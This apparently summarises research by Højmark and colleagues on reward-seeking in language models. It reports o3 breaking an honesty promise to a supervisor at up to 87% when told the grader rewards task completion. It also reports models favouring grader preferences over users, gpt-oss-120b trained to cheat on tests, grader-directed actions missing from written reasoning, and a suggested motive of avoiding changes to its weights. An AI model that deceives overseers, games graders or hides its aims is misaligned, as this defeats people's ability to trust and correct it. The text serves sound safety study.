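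In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. With about 300 trials per condition, the models broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
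|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The 87% figure is close to the rate before the model had seen any documents, so the documents about task completion didn't make it much less honest than it already was. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which led the model to keep its promises. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because they all mentioned honesty and promises so often.

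The researchers also used preferences with no moral content, such as which kind of loop code should use. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a disagreement between two parties that were not graders, which makes it less likely that o3 had simply become more responsive to any stated preference. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

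Varying the training environment worked in CoinRun but may not work here. Placing the coin at random penalises an agent that always runs right, because the reward is for reaching the coin. A model that tries to satisfy the grader is never penalised for this if it correctly predicts the grader's judgement, because that judgement determines the reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that more varied training alone won't remove reward-seeking.

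Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Some models also recognised the tests. One of them, gpt-5.5, treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred.

These experiments show that a model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does, which is stronger evidence than a probe or a transcript could give, but they don't show why. A model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. One way to separate them would be to convince the model that the grader still scores its answers but that the scores no longer have consequences.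 A model that sought approval only as a means would then have no reason to continue.
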